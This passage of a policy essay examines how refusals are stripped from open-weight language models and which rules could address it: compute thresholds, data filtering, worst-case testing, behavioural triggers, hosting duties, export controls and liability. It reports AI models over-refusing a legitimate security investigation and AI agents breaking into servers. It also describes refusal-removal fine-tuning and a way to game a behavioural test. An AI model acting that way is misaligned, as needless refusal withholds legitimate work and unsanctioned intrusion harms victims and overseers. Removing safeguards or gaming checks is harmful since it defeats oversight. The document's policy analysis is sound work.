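or about 810 billion. The whole original training used 550 billion. Anyone prepared to spend that much could train an equivalent model from the beginning, with no filter and no refusals, and have compute left over. No defence can make an attack cost more than that, because the attacker would simply start again.

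Removal can use more compute on a larger model before it registers, since the original training used far more compute. The next table shows how many tokens full fine-tuning would need to meet each of the EU's two tests. LoRA would need about 50% more tokens.

| Model | Tokens to reach the fallback | Tokens to reach a third of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | 810 billion | 183 billion |
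| Llama 3 8B | 690 billion | 5 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | 79 billion | 5 trillion |
| Llama 3 405B (systemic risk) | 1.4 trillion | 5 trillion |

The lowest number in the table, 79 billion tokens, is 260 times what O'Brien and colleagues used and more than 20 times all the Wikipedia text in their training data. It also comes from the fallback threshold, which would hardly ever apply to Llama 3.

Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing suppression takes more tokens in larger models, but this growth is unlikely to close the gap. Even if the tokens needed rose in proportion to the number of parameters, which is faster than in their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model would require about 140 million tokens, or 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is still 560 times too little to reach the threshold. Extrapolating from 1 billion parameters to 70 billion is risky, but only an error about that large would change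 the conclusion.

The designers of these defences aren't trying to raise the compute needed for removal to the EU's threshold. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original training compute, reasoning that such attackers could train their own model. The EU's threshold is a third of the original training compute, which is surely a significant fraction, so a defence that forced attackers to reach it would have to withstand the attackers they exclude.

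### What filtering cannot keep out

Filtering training data mostly doesn't make refusals harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues examined a small model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered one. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for tendencies that require no particular knowledge, such as complying with a request.

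Filtering reduces what removal exposes. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure multiplies accuracy by compliance. If the altered models complied with 95% of requests, O'Brien's multiple-choice scores, corrected for guessing, would give about 0.23 on this measure without the filter and 0.12 with it. Neither number is high, because O'Brien's team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard biology questions. It is still unknown whether filtering would help as much with a model that knows and reasons far more. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also warns against treating missing information as a guarantee of tamper resistance.

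Computer security is a harder case than biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and models learn that skill from ordinary code, which no developer wants to leave out. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology. TAR lowered Llama's score on security questions to 28.6% after attacks, with a smaller loss of general knowledge than when it was used on biology. But the security questions were multiple-choice, and the test of general knowledge didn't involve writing programs, so the result doesn't show whether the model could still attack a computer or do useful programming. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that suppressing hacking would do particular damage to programming, the nearest subject and one of the main things people use these models for. Suppressing medicine hurt their largest model's answers in biology, the subject nearest to medicine, between three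 and four times as much as its answers in general.

A user can also give a filtered model the information it lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, the filtered models did well. The researchers add that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That seems fair for a single fact, but less so for a project that combines hundreds of papers, where reading is a large part of the work. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also points out that people who run a model themselves may not have to change its weights.

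Filters also remove a good deal of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites test results for O'Brien's list of terms, which caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set (recall), but only 44% of the documents it caught were hazardous (precision). That share was presumably lower in ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer. The list excluded over 8% of the training documents, while a version that also used the language model, at a less cautious setting, excluded under 1%.

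### What a higher cost would still buy

The attack that the filtered model resisted cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps could continue for a few thousand more at little extra cost.

The researchers expect the training text to be the main obstacle. The papers they used come from WMDP, which cost more than $200,000 to make, although that sum also paid for the test questions and for two other subjects. They think a suitable set might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. If so, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computation, and a threshold in FLOP would not count any of that expense. A government laboratory could assemble such a set, but a newsroom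 that can strip a model's refusals in ten minutes could not, and neither could most of the hobbyists who now publish altered models.

However, only the first person has to spend the extra compute if that person publishes the result. Requiring more compute therefore helps most when very few people are able to remove the refusals and want to publish the result. It may also delay publication. A delay of months, instead of the 20 days it took with Llama 3 70B, would give others time to prepare for what the model can do.

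Modest defences are also useful to companies that fine-tune models for their customers. These companies can limit the number of training steps and screen out most harmful examples. An attacker is then left with something like the weak attack whose effect Hossain and colleagues reduced with tuned defences.

Filtering training data also helps honest users, who can weaken a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' knowledge of hazardous biology did not increase, while safeguards added after training quickly stopped working.

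## Which rules that do not count compute could reach refusal removal?

Without counting compute, legislators can still regulate what developers publish, how altered models behave, who distributes them and what people do with them. Rules that apply before release have a great advantage because nobody can take back published weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found to produce sexual images of children only after its release. The model was eventually taken offline, but copies still circulate.

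### Testing a model in its worst state

A developer that assumes somebody will remove a model's refusals can test the model without them before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. This training adds ability as well as exposing existing ability, so the test covers a more skilled attacker than one who only removes refusals.

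The researchers found that the resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level of OpenAI's risk policy in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The test did not prevent people from removing the refusals. They have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without them, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. If OpenAI's estimate was right, those versions add little danger in biology or hacking. The test did not cover more ordinary harms, such as fraud, for which a much weaker model may be good enough.

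Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach relies on a moving target and on the company's internal framework, with no outside oversight. The moving-target objection applies more to the comparison with open-weight models than to the one with o3, because o3 is below High, a level that stays fixed unless OpenAI changes its policy. Comparing each release only with the best existing open-weight model is riskier. If every new release raised the best available ability by 5%, fifteen releases would double it without any single developer making a large increase.

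The lack of oversight is a harder objection to answer. Voluntary testing covers only the developers who choose to do it, and they are probably the ones who already worry most. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

The European Union comes closest to making such a test compulsory. The AI Act's testing duties for systemic-risk models also apply to open-weight models, and many developers meet them by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the Code as committing signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, meaning one at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". OpenAI published its method in 2025 and offered it as guidance for others, so a developer would struggle to argue that testing a model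 only with its refusals intact is still state of the art. But the commitment does not mention fine-tuning, so a company could dispute this reading.

The framework METR describes compares the measured risk with a set of tiers and then assesses how well the developer's mitigations reduce it. For an open-weight model, refusal training should get almost no credit at that stage, but filtering hazardous material out of the training data should get some. Developers would then have a reason to invest in defences that survive fine-tuning. A compute threshold would still determine which developers are presumed to need the test, but it would not be needed to detect refusal removal.

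### DeepSeek's safety margin

In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, set out conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek would assign each model to one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

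| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's red lines |

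The red lines give DeepSeek's policy a limit that does not depend only on what competitors have released. They draw on a framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha. The lowest tier is more relaxed, on the reasonable assumption that a malicious user would choose the stronger model already available, but that is little reassurance if the stronger model should never have been released.

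DeepSeek would test all candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service. Leaving those out is sensible, but the model may still refuse, because refusals are in the weights. If it refused throughout the test, the test could miss dangerous abilities that someone could unlock a day after release by removing the refusals. The test therefore needs to measure what the model can do, either by removing its refusals or by asking questions in a form that does not trigger them.

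This matters because DeepSeek treats a model's inclinations as part of its risk. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the business news outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. That distinction is fair for a model on the company's own machines but weak for published weights, because a few minutes of fine-tuning can change what a model is inclined to do.

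From the middle tier upwards, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights. Its members come from the company's departments, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the technology site Zhidx, reports that DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro model from Concordia AI, which published the results in November. Neither arrangement gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

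It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. DeepSeek posted it on the evening of 3 December, and by the next day 观察者网 found that the company had removed it from its website. Even if it returns, 刘 writes, it is uncertain whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### A trigger based on behaviour

A second rule could place duties on anyone who publishes or sells an altered version of a published model that complies with many more harmful requests than the original. The EU's "significant change" wording might leave room for this, although its main indicator is compute. A rule based on behaviour would treat fine-tuning and weight edits alike. It would also be easier to enforce than a FLOP count, because an inspector could download both versions and compare them.

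Training on Qi and colleagues' hundred harmful examples raised the share of answers with the top harm score by about 80 percentage points, and training on ordinary instructions raised it by about 16. A rule triggered by a 30-point rise in harmful answers would cover only the first case, while a 10-point trigger would cover both. The rule needs some leeway because a company can make a model less safe by accident, as the temporary 17-point drop in Thomson's safety score suggests.

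The comparison itself would take little compute. Generating 500-token answers to 1,000 requests with an 8-billion-parameter model takes

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

or about 27 seconds on an H100 at 30% utilisation. Generating text often uses processors less efficiently than training does, but even at 3% utilisation the job would take under five minutes. Another model could do the first round of scoring. People would have to review the close cases, and the eleven different evaluations that Volkov found suggest that they would first have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer.

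If the test questions are public, a modifier could also cheat with little effort by training a model to refuse those questions and answer all others. Inspectors could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but modifiers would then have no sure way to check in advance whether they had duties.

A more serious gap is that some models hardly refuse even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. A rule triggered by a fall in refusals would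 miss GLM-5.2 and any altered copy of it, because the original had no refusals to remove on those tasks.

The law could instead set a maximum level of compliance with harmful requests, whether or not someone had altered the model. This would cover GLM-5.2, but also many raw models that developers publish before refusal training and researchers use for ordinary work. Adding a test of dangerous knowledge would narrow the rule. On FAR.AI's measure, which multiplies accuracy by compliance, a limit of 0.7 would cover the largest altered Llama but not the smallest, if both complied with 95% of requests. Some combination of the two tests looks like the best design for a behavioural rule, since compliance matters most when the answers are good.

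A rule based on the modifier's purpose would be simpler but less reliable. Thousands of people now label their altered models with the name of the technique that removed the refusals, presumably because the label attracts users. If the label brought legal duties, many would drop it. People also use the same model for different purposes. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska research consortium that studies altered models, told NPR that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

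### Duties for the sites that share models

The sites that host altered models are easier to find than most of the people who modify them. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched the Nebraska consortium demonstrate altered models. Anyone can find thousands of these models on Hugging Face, although WXXI News quotes one of the members, Andy Ogles, as saying that such material was available "on kind of the black market". A duty on a few large sites would therefore reach much of the supply.

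Hugging Face could probably afford to test every model on its site. If all of the more than 700,000 models counted in 2025 were 8-billion-parameter language models, running the 1,000-request test on each would take about 5,200 H100-hours in total, or $16,000 at $3 an hour. At 3% utilisation it would cost ten times as much. This estimate is rough, because many of the models are not language models and some are far larger, but the cost of running the tests is clearly not the main obstacle. Reviewing the results and handling appeals from people whose models were wrongly removed would very likely cost more.

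Deciding which models to remove is harder. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report* says hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". A lack of refusals does not prove such a purpose. Instead of removing a capable altered model, a site could require users to identify themselves before downloading it. This would preserve access for security researchers but end the privacy that draws some people to these models.

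Removing altered models from large sites would not affect private copies, smaller sites or sites in countries without the rule. The original model would still be available, and anyone with suitable software could alter it again in minutes. The developer of the program that the Financial Times used told NPR that he was working to keep it available if sites took down altered models. Hosting duties would therefore do little to stop a determined person. They could still affect the much larger number of people who download an altered model and would not know how, or bother, to make one themselves.

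The same developer argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will lock in their power permanently. He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable to ask. This is a fair reason to want public rules and a right of appeal. It is a weaker reason to let everybody download a model that could help with a biological weapon, because wide access to that ability makes ordinary people less safe too.

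### Export controls

Export law governs the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, so it seems a natural way to control model weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if they apply at the right points in the process.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. The order was crude, but it worked immediately because Anthropic held the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, nobody could have switched off the copies.

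A licence requirement could stop an American company from publishing a new model, but the 2025 export rule, since rescinded, did not restrict publication. American law has much less power over models developed abroad, such as Kimi K3 and the GLM series. An American who downloads a Chinese model imports it, and removing its refusals at home involves no export.

The computing power needed to train the next model is easier to control. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required some data centres outside the United States to get permission before remotely providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the rule could delay GLM-5.5, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations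 said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

This rule restricts access to processors rather than weights, so it would affect refusal removal only indirectly, by delaying new models that people could alter. People can still alter models already published, using hardware they own. The rule's effect may also fade. Paul Triolo, a consultant cited by VOA, says that Chinese developers vary in how much they depend on foreign data centres. Zhipu and DeepSeek, for instance, have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese processors.

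### Punishing the harm instead

Criminal law already covers fraud and bomb plots, whether or not the offender used an AI model. Applying it doesn't require defining an altered model, and it doesn't restrict researchers. But police can enforce it only if they learn of the crime, and a model on someone's own computer leaves no record with a provider. WXXI News describes a person in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. This came to light because the person boasted about it. By contrast, Anthropic could ban and report accounts that used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, as CBS News reports, because the requests passed through its own systems.

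Punishment also does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack. A rule that applies only after harm on that scale comes too late, however severe its penalties.

Civil liability, meaning a duty to compensate victims, would have less effect on hobbyists than on companies with customers and assets, such as the one reportedly selling access to GLM-5.3 without safeguards. Hardly any hobbyist could pay a meaningful share of the damage from a large attack. Even a victim suing a company would have to show that the altered model made a difference, which is difficult when the attacker could have downloaded a similar one for free.

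Courts would also have to decide who is responsible when one company trains a model, someone else removes its refusals, another person compresses the result and a website hosts it. Holding the original developer liable would at least put the burden on someone able to prevent the harm, by filtering the training data or withholding the weights. But it might also persuade cautious companies to stop publishing weights, even for models that pose little danger.

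An altered model can do harm by encouraging a user as well as by giving information. Hunter told NPR that he worries more about the encouragement, such as a model cheerfully praising the idea of making a bomb. A lonely user might find similar instructions in a library, but without the encouragement. Tests that score only accuracy will miss this harm, and a criminal law that applies only to dangerous instructions will not cover it. A suit for damages needs a defendant, and the person who altered the model may be anonymous.

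### The case for allowing altered models

Refusals also hinder people with good reasons to ask. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked its attempts to take apart the attackers' code, apparently misclassifying the investigation as an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will discuss an attack in detail. The report does not say that anyone had removed the open-weight models' refusals, so it supports access to open weights more directly than access to models with their refusals removed.

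In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that such models help defenders match attackers who already use advanced AI, and let more people find and fix flaws. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed their claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells processors to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

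The letter is a strong objection to a general ban, but a rule could be much narrower. A duty to test the most capable models without their refusals would exempt almost all open-weight models, so security researchers could keep working with altered versions of them. Researchers would lose out only if a developer withheld a model because the test showed it was too dangerous, and even then they might get supervised access.

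In the United States, the First Amendment may limit even a narrow rule, because courts are particularly suspicious of laws that require permission before publishing speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. That seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after developers and regulators had relied on it for years.

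The constitutional risk probably also depends on what triggers the rule. A rule that applies because a model will answer certain questions looks much more like regulation of content than a compute threshold, which applies regardless of what the model writes. But such a rule is far better at identifying models without refusals. Legislators could reduce the constitutional risk by basing the rule on a model's demonstrated ability to cause mass harm, and by requiring tests and reports instead of permission to publish where possible.
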